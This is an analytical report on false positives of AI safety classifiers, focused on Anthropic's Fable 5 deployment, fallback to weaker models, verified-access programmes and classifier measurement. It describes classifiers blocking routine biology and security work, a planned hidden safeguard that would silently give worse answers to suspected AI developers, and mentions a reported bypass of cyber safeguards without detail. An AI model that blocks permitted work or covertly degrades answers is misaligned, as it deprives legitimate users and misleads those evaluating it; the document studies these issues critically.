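A guard's false-positive rate can also differ between tests. *Safety Reconstructed* reports no false positives for Google's ShieldGemma on NotInject. In *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and final answers, the ShieldGemma models were among those that blocked large amounts of safe content. NotInject tests only whether a guard overreacts to one kind of wording, so a guard that doesn't check for prompt injection will pass it easily.

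Results may not be comparable even when the tests share a name. GradSafe flagged 5.93% of OR-Bench prompts in *PGuard* but 0.20% in *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which concerns guards for encrypted conversations. Different settings or a different selection of prompts could explain the gap. Llama Guard flagged 2.20% of the prompts in *HE-Guardrail*, or 22 out of 1,000. *HE-Guardrail* attributes GradSafe's lower rate to more permissive detection and does not treat it as proof of a better guard. A guard that flagged nothing would have a false-positive rate of zero, so the rate means little without the detection rate.

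Testing on real conversations only partly predicts how often a classifier will refuse in production. Cunningham and colleagues set both the two-classifier system and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In production, the two-classifier system refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. Both rates were lower than on WildChat, but they differed from each other by almost a factor of two, even though the systems had the same refusal rate on the test.

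Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They adjusted several safeguards to block 1% of 805 general instructions, but the safeguards blocked a different share of other harmless prompts. One of their activation probes was better at telling two collections of harmless prompts apart than at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. It had apparently learned to recognize style or source as much as danger, which would explain why its error rate changed with the collection.

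They also found that testing safeguards separately can underestimate how often a combined system refuses harmless prompts. From the individual results of seven safeguards, they estimated that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Some safeguards alter the prompt before the next one receives it, so separate tests may miss errors that occur only in combination. Both rates are far higher than any product could accept, and they come from small, older open models, but developers who add safeguards one at a time could underestimate false refusals in the same way.

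Public tests are also too small to measure the false-positive rates that developers now advertise. On a set of 805 prompts, one wrong flag gives a rate of 0.12%, more than twice Anthropic's production rate. If a guard flags none of 1,000 harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

A developer can measure the false-positive rate much more directly on its own traffic by running the classifier in shadow mode and having people read a random sample of the exchanges it flags. If reviewers read 400 flagged exchanges and judged 340 of them harmless, they would estimate that 85% of all flags were wrong, give or take 3.5 percentage points. If the classifier flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, its false-positive rate would be about 0.043%. Sampling only flagged exchanges is enough because every false positive is a flag, but the reviewers must know enough science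 to recognize a harmless question.

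## False positives in biology, chemistry and security work

Suppose a developer's classifiers wrongly flag 0.05% of all traffic, and 2% of traffic concerns life science. If every false positive is in life science, the classifiers wrongly flag 2.5% of that traffic. A biologist who asks 40 questions a day would have about one wrongly blocked each day.

The false-positive rate in a single field is

$$f_{\text{field}} = f \cdot \frac{s}{q}$$

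where $f$ is the false-positive rate on all traffic, $s$ is the share of false positives that fall in the field, and $q$ is the field's share of traffic. Small fields can do much worse than 2.5%. If toxicology made up 0.2% of traffic and received half of all false positives, the classifiers would wrongly flag 12.5% of it.

These examples assume that false positives are heavily concentrated in certain subjects. To find out how concentrated they are in a real system, a developer has to measure them for each subject separately.

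### Chemistry questions in the 2025 tests

In the appendices to their 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on three sets of chemistry questions. The rates are far higher than the one they reported for general traffic:

| Questions | Rate |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations on all subjects | 0.38% (added refusals) |
| MMLU chemistry | 1.50% (false positives) |
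| WildChat chemistry | 3.4% (added refusals) |
| GPQA chemistry | 26.05% (false positives) |

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions at about the level of school and college exams. GPQA contains graduate-level questions that specialists wrote to be hard even for people with internet access. The classifiers flagged GPQA chemistry questions about 17 times as often as MMLU questions, although answering an exam question presumably doesn't enable anyone to make a weapon.

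Sharma and colleagues think the classifier didn't understand enough chemistry to tell difficult from dangerous. In support, they found that larger classifiers generally had fewer false positives on both sets with robustness fixed at 20%. That is a low level, so the trend could be weaker at the stricter settings a developer would use.

A developer may be able to interrupt chemists less often by using more compute. A cascade would need much less extra compute than a system that runs its largest classifier on every exchange.

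The WildChat test is closer to ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick out chemistry conversations, kept those it was at least 99% confident about, and sampled 500 single questions and 500 longer conversations. Claude refused 3.6% of them on its own, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling the refusal rate to 7%. With 1,000 examples, the 3.4% has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points.

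Some of the blocked requests may have been harmful, and therefore correctly blocked. The paper's main text calls these conversations benign, but the filter described in its appendix checked only whether they were about chemistry.

On these figures, the classifiers blocked chemistry conversations about nine times as often as conversations in general. This is a large difference, but the false positives were far from confined to chemistry. If chemistry made up 2% of traffic and received all of them, the ratio would be 50.

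Chemistry probably accounted for a minority of the blocked conversations. If the 3.4% rate also held on Claude.ai, chemistry would have to make up 11% of all conversations to explain the whole 0.38% increase. If its share were 3%, it would explain about a quarter of the increase. The rule against teaching Claude a cipher or a new language may account for some of the rest.

In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues also reduced false positives on particular subjects. They found harmless topics that the classifier refused too often, added them to the harmless list and retrained the classifier. Anthropic did much the same for Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, after many more people had complained.

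### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

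Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. Anthropic no longer thought this was enough because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because newer models could do more real scientific work. Its example was the design of adeno-associated viruses, which deliver gene therapies. Fable's underlying model was good at predicting how a genetic change would affect the virus's outer shell, and Anthropic feared that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. For the time being, it diverted most biology and chemistry requests.

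The under-5% figure is the share of sessions in which the system diverted at least one request, regardless of how many it diverted. It includes correctly diverted attacks as well as harmless requests, such as a student's homework question. Anthropic published the figure on launch day, so the data presumably came from early users or internal testing. The company called it "early data" and did not say how many sessions it had counted.

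The share of sessions affected can be under 5% even if the product hardly works for biologists. Suppose that 4,000 of 100,000 sessions concern biology, chemistry or security. If the system diverts at least one request in 90% of those sessions and in 1% of all others, it affects 4,560 sessions, or about 4.6%. With rules this broad, the overall share mainly reflects how few people use Claude for these subjects.

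Complaints about Fable 5's false positives began almost immediately. The journalist Timothy B. Lee writes in Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* that he asked it "What is protein?" the day after launch and the system switched him to the weaker model. By the time he published the article, the same question got a normal answer.

Security professionals had similar trouble. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, complained that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*). Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told the trade magazine CSO that the system had diverted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. In July, the company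 Luta Security argued that "trigger-happy guardrails" hurt defenders and wasted compute while adversaries kept working.

Later that summer, Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users had also reported sessions stopping mid-task.

These reports show that the classifiers diverted routine professional work, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happened, because people rarely post about questions that went through. Still, the complaints match Anthropic's own description of the safeguards, so there is little reason to doubt that they were typical for people in these fields.

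Anthropic argued that waiting for more precise classifiers would have been worse for most users, and estimated that it would have delayed Fable's general release by weeks or months. Biologists whose questions went to Opus 4.8 had roughly the same service as before the launch, while programmers and lawyers had a better one. This is a reasonable argument for a temporary restriction, but it is weaker for security researchers, because their ordinary work overlaps with programming, which is what most people wanted Fable for.

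### The stricter classifier of July

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier has a success rate of over 99% against the reported technique. It also says that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during "routine coding and debugging tasks", but does not say how much more often. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reports this increase without giving a number.

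By Anthropic's account, the security gain was small. The technique had led Fable to find software vulnerabilities that Opus 4.8 and two other companies' models could also find. In the one case where Fable demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability, every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Programmers therefore put up with more interruptions so that Anthropic could block help that attackers could already get from other models. Anthropic may have had little choice, because it was trying to get the controls lifted.

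Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that they found both versions extraordinarily strong at resisting attack, but that finding doesn't show how often the classifier would interrupt programmers.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. It says that a wider margin helps the classifiers miss fewer real attacks and means that many jailbreaks reach only material inside the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

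### Mistaken and intended blocks

Users call any block on honest work a false positive, whether the classifier made a mistake or the developer wanted the request blocked. A block is a mistake if a classifier that applied the developer's written rules without error would have allowed the request; otherwise, it is intended.

By this test, blocks in the safety margin are mistakes. Anthropic needs the margin only because its classifiers can't reliably separate harmless requests from harmful ones. It chose to accept these mistakes in advance, but still calls them false positives.

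It is less clear whether the protein question was a false positive. Anthropic meant to divert most biology requests at launch, so even a perfect classifier might have diverted this one. In August, however, Anthropic called the many biology questions blocked during the launch period false positives, judging them by what it hoped to allow eventually rather than by the rules its classifier was enforcing at the time.

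Mistaken and intended blocks need different remedies. More training data or a larger classifier can reduce mistaken blocks, but intended blocks will remain, however accurate the classifier becomes, until the developer changes its rules or exempts users it has checked. Either kind of change can lower the block rate, and the figures Anthropic published from August onwards combine the effects of both.

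### The reductions from August to November

Anthropic announced on 7 August that it had retrained the classifier and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Users could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, lab results or school biology, and clinicians would get more help. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

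If the 85% applies to all biology fallbacks, the new classifier would divert 15 of every 100 requests that the old one diverted at launch. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that can serve both good and harmful ends. If it catches all the research of this kind that the old one caught, such requests made up at most 15 of the original 100. At least 85 were therefore questions that Anthropic was willing to let Fable answer two months later.

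Anthropic's later post *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on 1 September, describes the result differently, saying that the classifiers fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, a subset of biology questions. If such requests had made up 70 of every 100 fallbacks and nothing else changed, the total would have fallen by only about 60%. Press coverage also varied. Constantin reported 85% fewer fallbacks, while Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* reported 85% fewer blocks on harmless questions.

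On either reading, the reduction depended on the user. A nurse or a student might have seen nearly all of the interruptions disappear, while a virologist might have noticed no change because the new rules still covered her field.

Fable 5.1 brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also described this in the same post as 60% fewer false positives. The two descriptions aren't equivalent, because part of the reduction came from a new rule that let Fable look for software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had previously blocked on purpose. Allowing that work helped defenders but did not make the classifier more accurate.

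Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which presumably included the stricter classifier from July. If that classifier had raised cyber blocks by a quarter, a 60% cut would leave half as many as at launch. Some of the improvement may therefore have reversed an increase from two months earlier.

Anthropic released *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing on Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork (an Anthropic tool for office work), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

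These three percentages are enough to estimate which field had more blocks. If nearly all blocks concern cybersecurity or biology, and cybersecurity accounts for a share $x$ of them, then

$$0.60x + 0.40(1-x) = 0.55$$

which gives $x = 0.75$. About three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks would then have been in cybersecurity. The published figures are rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. After the update, cybersecurity would still account for about two-thirds. This is consistent with a product that people use heavily for programming, where harmless work often resembles security work.

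Chaining the reductions gives a rough idea of the total change:

| Field | Fable 5, before the updates | After the first update | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 100 | 15 | 9 |
| Cybersecurity | 100 | 40 | 16 |

The two rows start from different dates and don't show which field had more blocks. The calculation also assumes that each percentage applies to the same mix of traffic, although the September cyber figure came from Claude Code and the November figures from three products. People may also have changed what they asked. If a biologist gave up on Fable in June, she would no longer add to the count of blocks, and the system would look more accurate.

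Press reports made the November figure sound better than it was. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* described it as a 55% reduction in "unnecessary" blocks, whereas Help Net Security reported fewer blocks overall. Total blocks also fall when a classifier stops flagging real attacks. Anthropic says robustness was unchanged, which is meant to rule this out, but the block figure also comes from Anthropic, and the coverage gives no number for robustness.

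Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but has looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable scored 55.8%. When Fable's cyber safeguards intervened on a task, Opus 4.8 generally completed it instead, which Anthropic acknowledges probably lowered Fable's scores. If the safeguards explain the whole gap, they made Fable fail about one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos could solve. Random variation may account for part of the gap, and the benchmark may contain more security work than a typical programmer does.

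### Two requests near the line

A researcher developing a live vaccine asks Fable why a weakened strain of a virus is growing poorly in cell culture. The question is about virology, which Anthropic restricts, so the system diverts it, as intended. Anthropic used live vaccines in its August post to show why biology is difficult, since scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

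When a legitimate user and someone with a weapons programme send exactly the same words, even a better classifier can't distinguish them from the conversation alone. To answer the legitimate user and refuse the other person, the developer needs evidence about who is asking, which verified access is meant to provide.

Later the same day, she asks what a table of side effects in a published vaccine trial means. Under the August rules, this is an ordinary medical question, so blocking it would be a mistake. Anthropic's false-positive rate should include the second block but not the first, although both interrupt the same legitimate project.

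The security case is harder to classify. A defender finds an attacker's exploit on a company server and asks Fable what it does and which other machines are vulnerable. Fable 5.1's published rules allow it to look for vulnerabilities but restrict searching for them in compiled programs, writing exploits, and penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). Anthropic's summary doesn't mention analysing someone else's exploit, so an outsider can't tell whether a block here would be a mistake.

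Later the same afternoon, while working on the same incident, the defender might ask Fable to write a working exploit to check that her repair holds. The classifier is clearly meant to block that request. Blocking her would clearly be a mistake if she asked for a summary of a news article about the attack.

The dividing line has also moved over time:

| Request | Launch rules | Rules in November 2026 | A block in November would be |
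|---|---|---|---|
| What a protein is | Mostly diverted | Allowed | Mistaken |
| What a lab result means | Mostly diverted | Allowed | Mistaken |
| Why a vaccine strain grows poorly | Diverted | Diverted | Intended |
| Whether source code has a vulnerability | Diverted | Allowed | Mistaken |
| How to write an exploit to test a repair | Diverted | Diverted | Intended |
| Why an ordinary program crashes | Allowed | Allowed | Mistaken |

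A developer can lower its false-positive rate without answering any more questions by declaring more subjects restricted. To prevent this, it should also publish the share of legitimate work in each field that its rules exclude. For professional virology on Fable, that share is probably close to 100%.

### What outsiders have measured

No independent test of Anthropic's 5%, 55%, 60% or 85% figures appears to be public. Outside organizations have tested how easily attackers can get past the safeguards, which doesn't measure how often the classifiers block legitimate biologists. Participants in an external bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and the UK's AI Security Institute also tried to break them.

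Comparable figures for other companies' deployed systems also appear to be missing. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how often its biology filter blocks scientists. Google's closest figure comes from tests in which its selected cyber probe flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. That figure doesn't separate security teams' code from anyone else's, and it covers the probe alone, not what Gemini users experience. Timothy B. Lee judged Fable's filters "almost certainly stricter" than those of any other leading model. He may well be right, but he based this on Anthropic's approach and his own use.

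A classifier could pass all the usual academic tests of over-refusal and still block most of what a virologist or an incident responder asks.

An outside test would be cheap to run because Fable notifies users when it diverts a request. If a university sent 1,000 questions of 50 tokens each and received 500-token answers, the tokens would cost about $20 at Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If the system diverted 3% of the questions, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. Most of the expense would be paying specialists to write realistic questions and sort them by whether Anthropic's rules allow them.

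Organizations that already use the model could provide better evidence. If 50 biologists each asked 20 questions a day for 20 working days, their employer would have 20,000 real exchanges and a notice for each one that Fable diverted. Someone in the laboratory could read the diverted questions and separate the mistakes from the intended blocks. This would give a false-positive rate for biology without assuming what share of Claude's total traffic concerns the subject.

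## What happens after a flag: refusal, fallback and verified access

When Fable 5 diverts a biologist's question, a weaker Claude model answers it. If Fable refused instead, its false-positive rate would be the same, but the biologist would get nothing. The cost of a false positive therefore depends on how the developer responds to a flag:

| Response | What a harmless user loses | What a malicious user gains |
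|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The whole answer | Knowledge that the classifier caught the request |
| Fallback with a notice | The difference in quality between two models | The same knowledge, and a weaker model's answer |
| A silently weakened answer | Some quality, and any way of knowing about it | A poor answer that may look like a good one |
| Review without blocking | Some privacy | The full answer, at the risk of a later ban |

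If a classifier wrongly flags 500 of a million harmless exchanges and refuses them, users lose 500 answers. If it sends them to a weaker model whose answers are worth 90% as much to users, they lose the equivalent of only 50. A developer that switches from refusal to fallback could then flag ten times as many harmless exchanges without making users worse off overall. This is probably one reason Anthropic was willing to launch Fable 5 with such broad rules.

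Fallback protects against misuse only if the second model can't do much harm in the relevant field. Review without blocking, as Anthropic does with Claude's self-assessments, suits misuse that builds up over many requests but doesn't help if a single answer could be catastrophic.

### Fallback in Claude's apps

At launch, Opus 4.8 answered everything that Fable's classifiers diverted. Anthropic now chooses the second model by subject, as it explains in two help pages, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*:

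| Model the user chose | Who answers a flagged cybersecurity request | Who answers a flagged biology request |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Nobody else, as biology requests don't fall back |

Opus 5 can take over in biology because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable at long research projects, but not in cybersecurity, where its own classifiers divert requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests. If a user tries to extract Opus 5's internal reasoning, which could help train a competing model, the system blocks the request and no other model answers it.

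Users lose very little when Opus 5 answers an everyday question in place of Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on Opus 5's release, reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on an index of nine general evaluations run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and that Fable 5 with fallback scored 60. A student who asks Fable about proteins probably won't notice a difference in quality if Opus 5 answers instead, but a vaccine researcher might, since she may have chosen Fable for abilities that Opus 5 lacks.

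Users see a notice that the model has changed, and the app labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. If they turn off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation instead, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. It isn't always obvious what to edit, because the user may not have typed the text that caused the flag. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories.

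After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, so one false positive can affect many later exchanges. In a session of 100 harmless exchanges, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, the weaker model will answer about 2.5% of exchanges on average if the user never switches back. That is 50 times the false-flag rate. Switching back may not help, because the flagged request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again.

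### What outside developers receive and pay

Companies that use Claude through its API, the interface for outside software, get a refusal unless they have set up fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the simplest arrangement, in which the company adds a setting to each request and Anthropic picks the second model based on the flag's category. The company can also name up to three models from a permitted list.

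The second model answers within the same request. If the flag comes partway through a streamed answer, the second model continues from the text already on the screen. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic sends later requests in that conversation straight to the second model, to avoid an attempt that the classifier would predictably stop. If the second model is overloaded, the customer gets the refusal.

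*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns that a retry button or background task often builds its own request and can leave out the fallback setting. In a system with several agents, each agent needs the setting, and only the agent that receives a flag moves to the weaker model.

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic did not charge for requests that its classifiers stopped before any output. By September 2026 it was charging for them in three categories: biology, the development of advanced AI models, and attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. It still doesn't charge for these requests when they concern cybersecurity. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and that it applies only where Anthropic measures few false positives.

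Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 each cost half that. For a request of 20,000 tokens and an answer of 500, with no caching, the customer would pay:

| Outcome | Charge for Fable | Charge for Opus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable answers | 22.5 cents | None | 22.5 cents |
| Cybersecurity flag before any output | None | 11.25 cents | 11.25 cents |
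| Biology flag before any output | 20 cents | 11.25 cents | 31.25 cents |

A false positive in cybersecurity therefore halves the customer's bill, while one in biology raises it by 39% and produces a weaker answer. A vaccine researcher also pays for her diverted virology questions, which Anthropic doesn't count as false positives.

The charge is unlikely to stop many attackers. Someone who sends 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens each would pay $5 in total if the classifiers flagged every one.

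Moving a conversation to the second model also adds a caching cost. If 19,000 tokens of the conversation were in Fable's cache, storing them again for Opus 4.8 would cost about 12 cents, compared with about 1 cent to read them from an existing cache. Anthropic refunds the difference through a credit, which it describes in *Fallback credit*. Customers who write their own retry software have to claim the credit within five minutes.

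### Which model gave the answer

Anthropic defends fallback by saying that an answer from Opus is "a far better experience" than an outright refusal from Fable. For someone who just wants an answer, this is hard to dispute. It is less convincing for a developer testing Fable to decide whether to buy it, because some of the answers may come from Opus.

Suppose a developer runs 100 tasks and the classifiers flag 20 of them. Fable would solve 60% of any group of tasks and Opus 40%. Without fallback, the score is 48, because each flagged task counts as a failure. With fallback to Opus, it is 56. Both scores are below the 60 that Fable would get by itself, and the 56 depends on how many tasks in the test happen to look dangerous.

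*Fallbacks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that when a model is being tested, a refused task typically scores zero, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Inspect, the institute's testing software, can instead stop with an error, or switch to a fallback model and record which model wrote each answer.

Developers who log the model they requested will credit Fable with answers that Opus wrote. Bricken and colleagues recommend using the record of each attempt that comes with the response, because once Anthropic has moved a conversation to the second model, later answers carry no marker of the switch.

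These problems have technical solutions only because Anthropic tells customers when it has changed the model. It originally planned not to tell them about the change for one kind of request.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

In Fable 5's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing advanced AI models, without telling them. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* lists the methods Anthropic planned to use. It could alter the user's prompt, use a steering vector to push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or give the model a small amount of extra training.

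A false positive under this system would have been very hard to detect. For example, a university researcher might ask Fable to help speed up a training program. If the classifier mistakes her for a competitor, Fable suggests a change that barely works. She may conclude that her idea was bad, or that Fable is worse at programming than it is. She also has no reason to report a mistake, so Anthropic loses some of the information it uses to improve its classifiers.

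Critics found the passage on launch day. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". According to Understanding AI, others worried that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities reliably. Late the following evening, Anthropic announced that it would send these requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user.

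A security argument for hiding a safeguard is that attackers can use visible flags to see which attempts got through. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of reworded versions of a forbidden request, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. To reduce that chance to about 10%, the developer would have to cut the miss rate to 0.1%, which with the same classifier means a stricter threshold and more false positives. If the safeguard is hidden, all 100 attempts produce plausible answers, and the attacker has to work out which are any good.

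This argument is strongest when the attacker can't judge the answers, as with a novice who wants a weapon. It is much weaker for AI development. A rival lab can run the code, measure the result and compare it with another model's, so it has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong. Students and small teams that trust the model and don't check are the most likely to be misled. Anthropic was right to drop the plan, even if that meant some extra false positives.

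There may have been few extra false positives. By September, Anthropic counted AI development among the categories with few false positives, although this may only mean that the rules cover very few requests. Even with the notice, *Behold Mythos!* objected to Anthropic restricting work that might compete with its own, and compared this to Microsoft banning Windows developers from writing rival applications.

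### How verified access reduces false positives

A developer can reduce false positives for everyone by raising the classifier's threshold, but attackers benefit too. With verified access, the developer raises the threshold or removes some rules only for people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

Suppose a classifier produces 500 false positives a day, and 300 of them affect security staff at companies that would pass a verification check. If looser rules for verified companies prevent 90% of those 300, the total falls to 230. The rules stay the same for everyone else, so an anonymous attacker still faces the same defence.

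AppSec Santa (2026), a site about application security, reports that Claude's classifiers blocked an organization's defensive work on a computer worm, then allowed work on the same worm once Anthropic had approved the organization's application. Reviewing an application is slower and more expensive than running a classifier, but it takes account of a person's identity and published work.

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals and merged it with Project Glasswing, through which it had given selected companies its strongest models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

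| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Two days | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations | Two weeks | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids | Organizations | None | 25 |

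The tiers apply to Opus and Sonnet from version 5.5 and to Mythos from version 5.1. They loosen only the cybersecurity safeguards, and some requests, such as those for denial-of-service attacks or extortion, remain forbidden in every tier.

A separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organizations looser biology safeguards for their own research. The vaccine researcher whose virology questions Fable diverts could use it if her employer applied and was approved.

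### The 50-trial test

Anthropic tested how the tiers affect Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. It ran each challenge five times at each level of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* gives the results:

| Access | Trials that the classifiers blocked | Trials that the model completed |
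|---|---|---|
| None | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The model itself caused the 16 failures with Red Team Access. If Opus 5.5 would also have completed about 34 trials under Defense Access without any blocks, the classifiers prevented roughly 30 of those completions.

The benchmark simulates attacks, and Defense Access is for people who investigate and repair systems, so most of the 46 blocks were presumably intended and the total shouldn't be counted as false positives. The test shows that the tiers separate attack work from defence fairly well, but it doesn't measure how often blocks would interrupt the ordinary work of an incident responder with Defense Access. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked on permitted tasks.

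The sample is also small. None of the 50 trials under Red Team Access were blocked, but the true block rate could still be about 6%, or higher because the trials cover only ten different challenges. Under Defense Access, four trials were completed on challenges that were impossible without access, so an attacker who passed this check, the lightest of the three, could sometimes complete an operation.

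### What verified access costs

Verified access lets legitimate users avoid some false refusals by applying for looser safeguards. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations provide their registration details, describe their security work and confirm that they follow certain practices, such as replacing API keys at least every seven days. These rules make sense because anyone who stole an approved company's key would also get the looser safeguards.

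Red Team Access requires more evidence. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation, for example, must have existed for at least a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates, and show a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic says reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand, but applicants who qualify for Defense Access get it while they wait. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access.

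If applying for verified access takes eight hours of staff time and each false positive wastes five minutes, an applicant must avoid 96 false positives to recover the time. A security team that runs into ten a day would do so in two weeks, but a programmer who runs into one a month would need eight years and will probably put up with fallback instead. Verified access therefore mostly helps people who are blocked constantly, and does little for the much larger number who are blocked occasionally.

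Some people can't get the access they need. An independent researcher can apply for Defense Access but not for Red Team Access, even if she does authorized penetration testing full time. A security company that wants to use its access for clients needs a second approval, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers write their own prompts.

Members also give up some privacy, because Anthropic requires them to let it retain their data to look for misuse, though it exempts some organizations. Anthropic also keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days, so ordinary Fable users lose some privacy without getting looser safeguards in return.

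OpenAI's programme has a similar structure. In May 2026, OpenAI described three levels for GPT-5.5: standard safeguards for everyone, more precise ones for verified defenders, and a version called GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialized work such as authorized penetration testing. The main difference is that individuals could seek access to GPT-5.5-Cyber by verifying their identity, according to The Star's *The AI wars are having a surprising cybersecurity benefit. Here’s how* (2026), whereas Anthropic reserves the equivalent tiers for organizations. OpenAI may still turn most individuals down.

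Both programmes give the companies considerable power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that they now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. One mistaken judgement could do far more harm than a blocked request, because a testing firm that relies on Claude could lose part of its business.

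### 133 million exchanges without protection

Verified access loosens safeguards for people the developer has checked. For eleven months, Anthropic unintentionally removed its biological safeguards for a large group of people it had not itself checked.

From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with bioweapons classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where it collects human feedback, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms. The contractors generated about 133 million exchanges in that time, and most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

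The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use, not the classifiers' accuracy. The setting turned off both blocking and logging, so there was no record of suspicious exchanges to review.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that many of those vendors could not have screened out people seeking a weapon, and that someone with that aim could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

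Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the period, and it marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which leaves 62. That is a small number for 133 million exchanges, but a search of this kind can miss well-disguised requests, and it can't undo an answer already given. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also now rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons less favourably than it did in February.

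Counting flags might have exposed the fault much sooner. At the 0.05% rate seen on ordinary traffic, the classifiers would have flagged about 66,500 of the contractors' exchanges, or 200 a day. If a platform records no flags for a week, its classifiers are almost certainly not running properly.

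## Choosing a threshold: robustness against refusals

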